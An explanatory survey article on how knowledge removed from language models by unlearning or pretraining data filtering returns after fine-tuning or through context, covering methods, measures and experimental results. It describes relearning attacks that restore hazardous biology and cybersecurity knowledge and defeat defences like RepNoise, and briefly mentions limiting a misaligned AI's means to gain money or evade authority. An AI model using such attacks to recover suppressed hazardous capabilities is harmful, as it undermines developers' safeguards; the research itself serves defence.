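# Relearning of Unlearned or Filtered Knowledge in Language Models

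## Removing knowledge from a language model, and what counts as its return

A language model learns facts, languages and skills by being trained to predict a very large body of text. Some of what it learns is unwelcome, such as private details about people, passages from copyrighted novels, and laboratory knowledge that could help someone do harm. Researchers have looked for ways to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model or to keep the model from learning it. Removed knowledge often returns after further training or after the model is given related text. This is usually called relearning.

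### Weights and context

A model consists of numbers called weights. Small research models have tens of millions of them, and Llama 3 8B, which is often used in experiments, has eight billion. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures the model's error, and it is higher when the model gave the true token a lower probability. The model's knowledge that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 is a tendency to put "1948" after the right words, and this tendency is spread over many weights rather than stored in a single one.

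Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of texts, and it usually changes the weights only a little. Context is the text the model can read while it works, such as the user's question, documents from a search, or the output of other software, and it does not change the weights. A model whose weights hold nothing about the WHO can still give the organization's founding year if the context includes it. Testers therefore distinguish closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights, from open-book questions, which come with a passage containing the answer.

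### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The developer prepares a forget set of text containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set containing the knowledge to keep. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Unlearning tries to match that model's outputs as closely as possible with a small fraction of the computation.

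Gradient ascent is the most direct method. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, so gradient ascent flips the sign and raises the loss on the forget set:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}}$$

The trouble is that this loss has no upper limit. The algorithm can go on making the forgotten text ever less probable, and the damage spreads to everything else the model does. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set:

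$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

α sets how much weight the formula gives to keeping the rest of the model's knowledge. At α = 0 the formula is gradient ascent again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, adjusted such settings until accuracy on the retained knowledge fell by no more than 5 per cent, which is a reasonable estimate of the loss a developer might accept.

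Other methods try to remove knowledge without optimizing the model's loss on the forget set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, towards a random vector on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on retain-set text. Training on wrong answers fine-tunes the model on false statements, such as that the WHO was founded in 1949, in the hope that they displace the true ones.

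Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by intention. They class gradient ascent and its variants as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and training on wrong answers as attempts to suppress it, in which the weights may keep the knowledge while the outputs stop showing it. But their survey also reports growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge behave much like methods meant to suppress it.

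### Filtering the training data

The alternative is pretraining data filtering, which removes text on a subject from the training corpus before training starts, so that the model never reads it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for a set of sensitive biology topics with a two-stage filter. Documents containing fewer than two keywords from a list passed the first stage, and about nine in ten did. The rest could then go to a small classifier, fine-tuned on documents that experts had labelled, which scored them by meaning and dropped those above a threshold. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computation as training. For most of pretraining, the team used a stricter filter that dropped every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the total. One version used the classifier to keep some flagged documents, but only in a short final phase.

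Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If an article on growing vegetables without soil contains one phrase about food poisoning, a filter for medicine must either discard the article or keep the phrase. Models can learn from such phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, showed some basic French because a few of those documents quoted French sentences. They built a classifier that labels single tokens, using the words on both sides of each one, and tested it on medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They then handled the labelled tokens in one of two ways. Under loss masking, the model still reads the medical words, but training never adjusts the weights to predict them. Under removal, a blank placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them, but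 some sentences are broken. For an equal loss of medical ability, models filtered by token kept more of their ability in biology than models filtered by document.

Either kind of filter selects text by topic, which is only a proxy for the capability the developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may help a model learn that capability without appearing to be about the topic, and a classifier will miss such text.

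### What counts as return

Suppose a developer removes the WHO's founding year from a model, checks that the model fails the question, and later finds that it answers "1948". Three different things might have happened.

A fact that returns after unlearning may have been in the weights all along. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter books and discussion of them, unlearned that material, and then fine-tuned again on excerpts from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked which character fights for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", but after the extra training it answered "Hermione Granger". Stored knowledge can also become accessible with no change to the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing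 keywords in the prompt was enough to revive "forgotten" material. Both studies used older models, but the problem persists in newer work. Rathi and Radford, using models they had trained themselves, found that the loss of RMU-treated models on medical text dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

A model may also answer correctly after relearning because the new data taught it the fact afresh. Hu and colleagues objected on this ground to an earlier test that used the first three Harry Potter novels as the relearning text and then asked questions that those novels answer. Such leakage can be much harder to spot. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions from a benchmark about invented authors, then tested it on other questions from the benchmark. Phi-1.5 is older than the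 benchmark, so it had no knowledge of these invented authors to recover. Its score on the other questions still rose substantially, because regularities in how the questions were written helped it answer. Anyone who ran the same test on an unlearned model might have mistaken the gain for a failure of unlearning.

Finally, a model may answer correctly because the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the biology in closed-book tests, did well when a passage supplied it, but this is not recall. Prompts can also carry answers in less obvious ways. Some testers use a computer search to find a string of 100 odd-looking tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string, with about 32,000 possible tokens to choose from, can hold roughly 1,500 bits of information,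 while a score of 55 per cent on some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string therefore has room for the answers, so a high score after adding it is weak evidence that the weights hold the knowledge. When they tested this on a small Llama model, a string they had optimised on a copy trained on the test questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

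To tell these cases apart, a tester needs comparison models. The original model, before any removal, shows how high the score could go. A model that never knew the subject, given the same fine-tuning or prompt, shows how much of the unlearned model's gain could come from the new text alone. Only a gain beyond that is evidence of something left in the weights. A simpler check for the prompt is to remove the passage and ask again.

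A model that never learned the knowledge in question is hard to obtain, because training a large model a second time costs as much as the first, and with a diffuse subject it may be unclear what to leave out. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a fact may derive from training records nobody can identify. Experimenters avoid these problems by using invented facts, or by working with models small enough to train both with and without the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did at 6.9 billion weights. Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data can change the verdict. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators. On a set of handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than a model that had never seen it, but on photographs of faces every one recovered more. The digit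 models had apparently acquired some active resistance to recovering the class, beyond simply not knowing it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) calls for a stricter comparison, between the internal representations of the unlearned and retrained models, because outputs can look right while a recoverable residue stays inside.

### Two measures

Held-out recovery asks whether removed facts return when the relearning data do not contain them. In the version by Deeb and Roger, the tester splits the removed facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group is no help in guessing the other, fine-tunes the unlearned model on the first group and examines it on the second. The score is a ratio:

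$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The original model goes through the same fine-tuning, because practice with the question format can raise a score by itself. A rate near 1 means the removal did little more than hide the facts.

A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact separately, in different layers of the network, then uncovering some would not uncover the rest, and the rate would be low even though the knowledge was only hidden. Deeb and Roger concede this. Random guessing also keeps the rate above zero. If the original model scores 90 per cent on four-option questions, guessing scores 25 per cent, which gives a recovery rate of 0.28. The test also depends on facts being independent of one another, and the invented-author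 benchmark shows how easily that assumption fails. The test suits dates and names, but it suits skills badly, because nobody can divide the ability to write software or negotiate a contract into halves where learning one doesn't help with the other.

Tokens to parity measures the effort of relearning as the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to match an otherwise identical model from which no knowledge was removed. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned on medical articles and counted the tokens needed for each model's loss on medical text to equal the unfiltered model's. They chose the learning rate that reached parity soonest for each model, since a poorly chosen rate would make any safeguard look stronger than it is. *DETER* (2026), which adds active suppression of a subject during pretraining, divides the token count by that of a filtered model of the same size. A value of 2 would mean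 that relearning takes twice as much text as it does after filtering alone.

Tokens to parity applies equally to filtered and unlearned models, whereas held-out recovery makes little sense for a filtered model, which should have nothing to recover. But the count can't show whether a model recovered old knowledge or learned the subject from nothing. Deeb and Roger made this complaint about relearning time in general, since there is no reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge. They add that some methods work by making fine-tuning slow, and those would score well even if the knowledge remained in the model. Using loss to measure parity is also a problem, because a model can get better at predicting the phrasing of medical articles well before it can answer a patient's question. Finally, tokens to parity covers only changes to the weights, so a model that reads its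 answer in the prompt needs no fine-tuning tokens at all.

### Economic and institutional knowledge, and why outside text matters

Most of the experiments concern biology or medicine, but the same techniques might also be used to remove knowledge of business, law and government. A system that designs alloys or proves theorems needs physics, chemistry and mathematics, but has little need to know how payments clear, how to set up a firm, what makes a contract binding or which public body grants which permit. Some designers would prefer it not to know these things, because if its goals turned out to be wrong, or someone misused it, it would have fewer ways to obtain money, hire people or get round an authority. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the closest idea in the unlearning literature, removing a model's knowledge of its own situation,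 such as who trains it and how.

The same paper gives a reason for doubt. Models may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge they kept, and ordinary writing contains far more about commerce and law than about virology.

A useful system may not stay as its developers left it, because it keeps taking in new information. The alloy designer searches the literature, reads suppliers' catalogues and receives messages about budgets and delivery dates, all of which contain pieces of the knowledge its developers removed. These pieces enter its context immediately. If the developers later fine-tune it on records of its own work, the pieces also reach its weights. Xu and colleagues warn that document stores, caches and an agent's saved memory can bring removed information back after a model update, so finding no trace of it in the model alone is little evidence that the deployed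 system lacks it.

The danger with an unlearned model is that a little text on the removed subject could restore knowledge the weights still hold. A filtered model should have no such knowledge to restore, but it can use what it reads. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable filtered model could learn a missing subject from a handful of examples supplied by a search tool. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they left the question to experiments at larger scale.

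## Fine-tuning experiments on models whose knowledge was unlearned

Since 2024, several research teams have tested how easily unlearned knowledge comes back. Most make a model unlearn certain facts, fine-tune it on text that lacks those facts, and then test whether it can recall them. The 2024 experiments used models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, which are small and old by today's standards, so the exact results are now mainly of historical interest. Unlearned facts also came back in 2026 tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, which are newer but no larger.

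### Relearning from text without the answers

Hu and colleagues considered an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, whether by downloading its weights or by using a fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. They therefore needed relearning text that was related to the missing knowledge but didn't reveal it.

For one experiment they used TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors that Feng and colleagues also used. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on the whole benchmark and then used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten of the authors. The relearning text mentioned one book by each author, and the test asked for the author's other books. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Given the first title, the original model supplied the second, while the unlearned model answered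 "Tensor Law" followed by nonsense. After 30 weight updates of fine-tuning on text that named only *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

To check that the relearning text had not itself taught the titles, the team used the same text to fine-tune a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the benchmark. That copy named none of the missing books. The unlearned model succeeded on 40 per cent of the test after 30 steps, but its success rate fell to 30 per cent at 48 steps and 20 per cent at 60 because it began to imitate the text it was training on. Its answer for Al-Kuwaiti at 48 steps was "Promise by the River Algiers". The Harry Potter model behaved similarly, recovering "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps but answering "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. A tester who looks at only one point in the fine-tuning could easily miss the recovery.

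On both benchmarks, recovery exceeded 70 per cent after light unlearning and declined as further unlearning moved the model away from its original state. Developers can't rely on heavier unlearning to limit recovery, though, because it also damages what the model is supposed to keep.

The paper's best-known result concerns WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make the relearning text, the researchers picked 15 questions, found public articles on the broad subject of each, had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general knowledge from them, and used a language model to discard any paragraph that contained an answer. They then put 70 questions to each model without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr 7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after gradient ascent and 5.2 after relearning. Those figures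 come from unlearning with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. When gradient ascent could change every weight, the score rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after relearning, so changing every weight did not prevent recovery any better.

The grader behind these scores measured how well a reply answered the question, and the unlearned model's replies were mostly strings of repeated fragments. Any training that got the model writing sentences again would raise its grade somewhat, whether or not the facts came back. For the books and the Harry Potter passages, the team could compare against a fine-tuned model that had lacked the knowledge, but no such model existed for the biology, which Zephyr had learned in pretraining. The team also varied the relearning text, which gives more convincing evidence. On the multiple-choice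 version of the questions, the unlearned model scored 24.7 per cent, about what guessing among four options gives. Relevant general text raised this to 47.8 per cent in English and 43.8 per cent in German. Gibberish left it at 25.1 per cent, so fine-tuning alone did not produce the gain.

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of each token in the forget set, given the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues suspected that it leaves the association between the tokens intact, so that fine-tuning that restores the first half of a familiar pair also brings back the second. To test this, they had Llama 2 7B memorise lists of common English first names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark" a set number of times. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off right after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. They then gave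 it 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often the model produced "Mark".

| Relearning steps | Pair seen once in training | Seen 3 times | Seen 5 times | Seen 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Recovery grew steeply with the number of times the names had occurred together, and a pair that had occurred only once did not return. Recovery also depended on the relearning text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair every time, a list of women's names did so 20 per cent of the time, and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, at 9 per cent. This is a toy experiment, and its percentages should not be applied to real knowledge. If the pattern holds more widely, the easiest subjects to bring back would be those whose facts often occur together, as facts in commerce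 and law seem to.

RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text. It cut Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8 to 30.9 per cent, and relearning restored it to 48.1 per cent. But the written answers hardly improved, going from 1.89 to 2.24 on the ten-point scale, and most of them consisted of one token repeated over and over. When the team used its knowledge of which part of the network RMU had altered, the score for written answers rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy was then lower, at 40.3 per cent. So the model still had the knowledge, but the ordinary relearning attack had not got the model to write it down.

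### Splitting the facts in two

Background text can leak hints, and Deeb and Roger designed their held-out test around this problem. They first made precise what removal would mean, using the founding year of the World Health Organization. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 rather than 1948. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Written formally, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

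$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so they estimated it with an attack.

They collected questions where knowing one answer does not help with the others, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided each collection into five groups of 157. Four groups, 628 questions in total, formed T, and the fifth formed V. They unlearned all five groups from Llama 3 8B using gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. For the unlearning step they rewrote the questions as ordinary sentences, since unlearning is supposed to remove a fact and not just the ability to answer one kind of quiz. Then they fine-tuned the unlearned model on T in multiple-choice form and tested it on V. They tried six learning rates, recorded accuracy after each of six passes through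 the data, and kept the best result. They repeated the procedure with a different group as V.

Besides the dated events, they repeated the experiment with questions from MMLU, a general examination in dozens of academic subjects, and with a version of WMDP from which they had cut near-duplicates and questions that test skills. Llama had learned all of this material in pretraining, and after the same fine-tuning the unlearned model regained at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy on it. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the recovery. In one series with RMU, they strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep had dropped to 25 per cent, and fine-tuning still recovered the unlearned dates.

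The 88 per cent overstates things a little. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the original model answers 75 per cent of V correctly and the unlearned model 66 per cent after retraining. The recovery rate is

$$\frac{0.66}{0.75} = 0.88$$

But a model that only guessed among the four options would already reach 0.25 / 0.75, or 33 per cent. To measure what the model got back beyond guessing, subtract the guessing rate from both scores:

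$$\frac{0.66 - 0.25}{0.75 - 0.25} = \frac{0.41}{0.50} = 0.82$$

Assuming that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest gives the same figure. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so a model with 75 per cent accuracy knows two thirds of the answers, and one with 66 per cent accuracy knows about 55 per cent of them, which is 82 per cent as many. Most of the knowledge has come back with or without the correction, so the conclusion for pretrained facts doesn't change. The correction matters much more when the recovery rate is low.

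Deeb and Roger found a low recovery rate in one experiment, in which they fine-tuned Llama on a list of invented people with random birth years and then unlearned the list. Retraining still recovered most of the birth years after RMU, but the recovery rate stayed below 35 per cent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Even those rates probably reflect almost no recovered knowledge, because a model that had never learned the birth years scored as much as 31.2 per cent on V after the same retraining. If the original model scored, hypothetically, 95 per cent, a raw recovery rate of 35 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 33 per cent, barely higher than that of the model that had never learned the birth years.

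Their tentative explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so unlearning can reverse the change. They tested only one dataset of this kind, a list of names and birthdays, and the result calls for some caution because it changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version, the list accidentally contained a few names twice, with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they removed the duplicates, and retraining no longer recovered it. If the corrected result is right, benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge learned in pretraining. A good deal of the literature relies on one such benchmark, TOFU.

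This kind of test could also miss knowledge that is still there. To check, the researchers built a model whose facts they knew were only hidden. They taught it invented birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98 per cent correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while holding the first half fixed, where the facts had to be. The unlearning took many attempts, and the best version correctly answered 35 per cent of the unlearned birthdays and 82 per cent of the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 per cent. The researchers say they don't know how well this carries over to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

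### Recovery from unrelated text

Both of these studies used relearning data with some connection to the missing knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, instead fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. They had unlearned biology as a whole from Zephyr 7B and the chat version of Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set. Their two methods were RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a term that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original's. They tuned both methods until accuracy on the benchmark was below 20 per cent while the model kept reasonable general ability. The figures show accuracy on the biology subjects of MMLU.

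| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

They ran the same experiment on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, where all eight results ended within two points of the original model's. The table gives results after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in most cases 100 were enough. A hundred steps on miscellaneous web pages can't teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

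A model that had lost its biology knowledge but still guessed would score about 25 per cent. All four models in the middle column scored far lower, and they often gave no usable answer. When Doshi and Stickland counted only the questions that Zephyr did answer after LLMU, its accuracy was 47 per cent. To a large extent, the unlearning had trained the model not to respond to biology questions, and some fine-tuning on ordinary text was enough to undo that.

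This may be compatible with the finding by Hu and colleagues that training on gibberish failed to restore Zephyr's unlearned knowledge, despite the apparent conflict. Web pages train a model to produce ordinary sentences, which gibberish doesn't, and that training may account for much of the recovery. The results on RMU are also compatible, because Doshi and Stickland tested with multiple-choice questions, where RMU had already failed, rather than written answers, where it had partly held up.

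### Sentence form and topic

If general web text can restore unlearned knowledge, it is unclear why some text restores more than other text. For a while, the accepted explanation was how closely the text's topic matched the unlearned knowledge. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu et al., sorts relearning text into three tiers. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the top tier describes the books' characters, the middle tier covers wizards and magic in general, and the bottom tier is "Lorem ipsum" filler. Models appeared to recover the most knowledge from the top tier and the least from the bottom.

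Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reran the comparison and found two problems. The tiers differed in size, and BLUR measured recovery after one full pass through each, so the larger tiers trained the model for more steps. Recovery also rises and falls during fine-tuning, so a single measurement may catch one tier at its peak and another at a low point. When they gave every tier the same number of steps, measured after each step and kept the best value, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the filler brought back about as much as the descriptions of the characters.

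They proposed that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. To measure form they used Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Scaled by length, it gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Born in 1948" and "Born in 1949" have 12 characters each and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92.

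The main experiment used TOFU again, with a Llama 2 7B chat model that had learned all 200 invented authors. Yoon and colleagues made the model unlearn ten of them and tested whether it could still give an author's full name when told where and when the author was born. They then compared two relearning sets. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as their birthplace or occupation. The other contained requests for full names in the same wording as the test, but for authors the model had not been made to forget. Similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the same-author set and 0.45 for the same-wording set.

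The set with the same wording was better at restoring the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors restored no names no matter how long it ran, while fine-tuning on name questions about other people restored the forgotten names after a few updates. With SCRUB, a method that alternates between driving the model away from its old answers on the forget set and repairing its performance on the other data, the names came back completely.

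This result is striking because the set that failed contained the answers. For example, "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" contains the name that is the answer on the test. However, that question goes from the name to the place, while the test goes from the place to the name. The two relearning sets therefore differed in the direction of the question as well as in topic and wording, and part of the effect may come from direction.

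Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect of wording to a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", that precedes the name in every answer. They compared the model's loss on the phrase with its loss on the name, and found that the ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Because every answer repeated the phrase, unlearning mostly made the phrase improbable and affected the names relatively little. Fine-tuning on any questions that use the phrase makes it probable again, and the model recovers the names as well. Their measurements inside the network are consistent with this explanation.

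This overturns BLUR's claim that recovery depends mainly on topic, which seems to have come in good part from unequal amounts of training. The broader finding from 2024, that an unlearned model can recover facts from text that doesn't state them, still holds. It is also more worrying now, because a company that sells fine-tuning could refuse customers' data on a forbidden subject but could hardly refuse all data that uses the same sentence patterns.

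Similarity of form may not be the main driver of relearning everywhere. The clearest evidence for its role comes from a benchmark of nearly identical questions whose answers are the names of invented people, but most of what a model learns in pretraining has no such template. The same study's reanalysis of BLUR attributes the results to similarity of form, but the differences in similarity are tiny. On WMDP the three tiers score 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18, and in the Harry Potter test the Latin filler scores 0.18, between the two English sets. The measure seems to have a floor at around that level for almost any two pieces of text. The web pages used by Doshi and Stickland had neither the form nor the topic of an examination question, yet they restored nearly everything. Shared wording is probably one effective way to restore suppressed answers, but there are others.

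### Unlearning built to resist relearning

Several groups have designed unlearning methods to resist later fine-tuning. Suppressed stock phrases may be the weak point, so Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set in many forms before unlearning it. The loss then rose about equally on stock phrases and names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied set, fine-tuning on the name questions never brought the names back. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors, against 0.16 with the original forget set. Both scores are low, so neither model worked well. The method was designed for a benchmark with one dominant template, and the only results for it here come from its inventors.

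Other methods have done less well in outside tests. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning can't easily restore them. Using a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, they split the questions into independent groups and retrained with a wide range of learning rates and durations. With the right settings, they reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They concluded that such methods can make fine-tuning harder without removing the knowledge, and that a patient attacker can get past them. They did not test a related method, Tampering Attack Resistance, because its own paper had already shown that fine-tuning a small set of added weights defeats it.

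More recently, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested NPO with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in *Not All Change Is Damage*. NPO is a milder relative of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the forgotten text becomes less probable. SAM trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the unlearning, which in principle should make relearning harder. They used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on two benchmarks: TOFU, which covers invented authors, and FaithUn, which covers facts about real people that the models had learned in pretraining. For both models on both benchmarks, NPO with SAM recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than plain NPO after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set. The gaps were three to five points and the team was promoting a rival method, so this is only modest evidence against SAM.

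Their own method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), starts from an objection to how people measure success. A model that has become bad at learning anything will also relearn little, and a test of relearning alone can't tell this apart from a defence that protects only the forgotten facts. UMU therefore rehearses the attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forgotten answers, records the resulting change in the weights, and applies that change both to the model it is defending and to an undefended copy. Training then minimizes

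$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \Delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta + \Delta)$$

where θ stands for the defended weights, Δ for the recorded change and λ for the weight on keeping other knowledge. The forget term penalizes any return of the forgotten answers after the change. The retain term compares the defended model with the undefended copy on other text, after both have undergone the same change. If the comparison used the copy as it was before the change, the training would treat ordinary learning as damage and try to reverse it.

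The scores below are for Llama 3.2 3B at release and after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, with the rest used for testing. TOFU scores measure overlap with the wording of the correct answer, and FaithUn scores are multiple-choice accuracy.

| Method | TOFU, at release | TOFU, after retraining | FaithUn, at release | FaithUn, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 0 | 48.1 |
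| Gradient difference with UMU | 18.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 0 | 52.6 |
| RMU with UMU | 13.7 | 52.3 | 0 | 15.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 0 | 8.5 |
| NPO with SAM | 19.6 | 22.6 | 0 | 11.7 |
| NPO with UMU | 17.7 | 15.1 | 0 | 4.5 |

UMU reduced relearning for every method, but more than half of the TOFU answers were still recoverable with RMU. Plain NPO already did well here, but it also damaged other knowledge, lowering accuracy on the FaithUn facts the model should have kept from 89 to 56 per cent. Hu and colleagues also reversed NPO's unlearning on Zephyr, along with that of other methods, raising its grade from 1 back to 5.08.

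The worry that a defence could leave a model less able to learn was justified. Li and colleagues trained one version of their defence with the comparison copy left unchanged, and with a high λ it had the lowest relearning of any version in that series, 9.7 on TOFU. After fine-tuning to sort news stories by subject, it reached 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for the model with ordinary gradient difference and 87 per cent for the original model. The matching version of UMU relearned slightly more, 11.3, but reached 85 per cent. A developer who compared only relearning scores could therefore have chosen a model that was worse at learning in general.

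UMU has not yet had the kind of independent test that RepNoise failed. Its rehearsals use small sets of added weights, and attacks that change all the weights were tried on only one model and one benchmark. In the FaithUn column, every method brought the score to exactly zero, whereas a model that had simply lost the facts would guess and get some answers right. Even after retraining, gradient difference with UMU scored 11 per cent, less than guessing would give on questions with four options. The model still seems to avoid the right answers, which it could do only if some trace of them remained in its weights.

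## Fine-tuning experiments on models trained without the knowledge

A model that never read about a subject should have nothing to recover, so fine-tuning has to teach it the subject from scratch. Three teams have measured how much text that takes, using models they trained themselves, and two of their results appear to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on about 305 million tokens about the missing subject and found that the models still resisted learning it. The *DETER* team found that a filtered model matched an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens. The two teams measured different things, which explains much of the gap but probably not all of it.

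### Resistance to 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in research papers and practice questions. To build a keyword list for filtering, they used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, then removed terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Both filtered versions used the list alone in the first phase. In the last phase, filtering with the list alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents, while filtering with the list and a classifier removed 4.96 per cent.

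The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, some of which can be answered without reading the question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original set, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right from the options alone. The researchers removed those, leaving 868. They also ran a harder version that doesn't show the model the options and instead measures which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 per cent on either test.

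| Test | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, then classifier in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, no options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored at or near chance on the harder test. When they could see the answer options, they scored nine or ten points above chance, so they had either kept some knowledge or found more shortcuts. The filter might also have lowered scores by removing exam-style biology text, leaving the models with little practice at such questions. To test this, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, with the unwanted topics removed. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

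For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's developers collected as a forget set. Two passes through the papers covered 305 million tokens and took up to 10,000 weight updates. The team did this four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. WMDP's developers wrote the benchmark's questions from papers in this set, so the training text contained at least some of the answers. The filtered models were still resistant to relearning, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after training.

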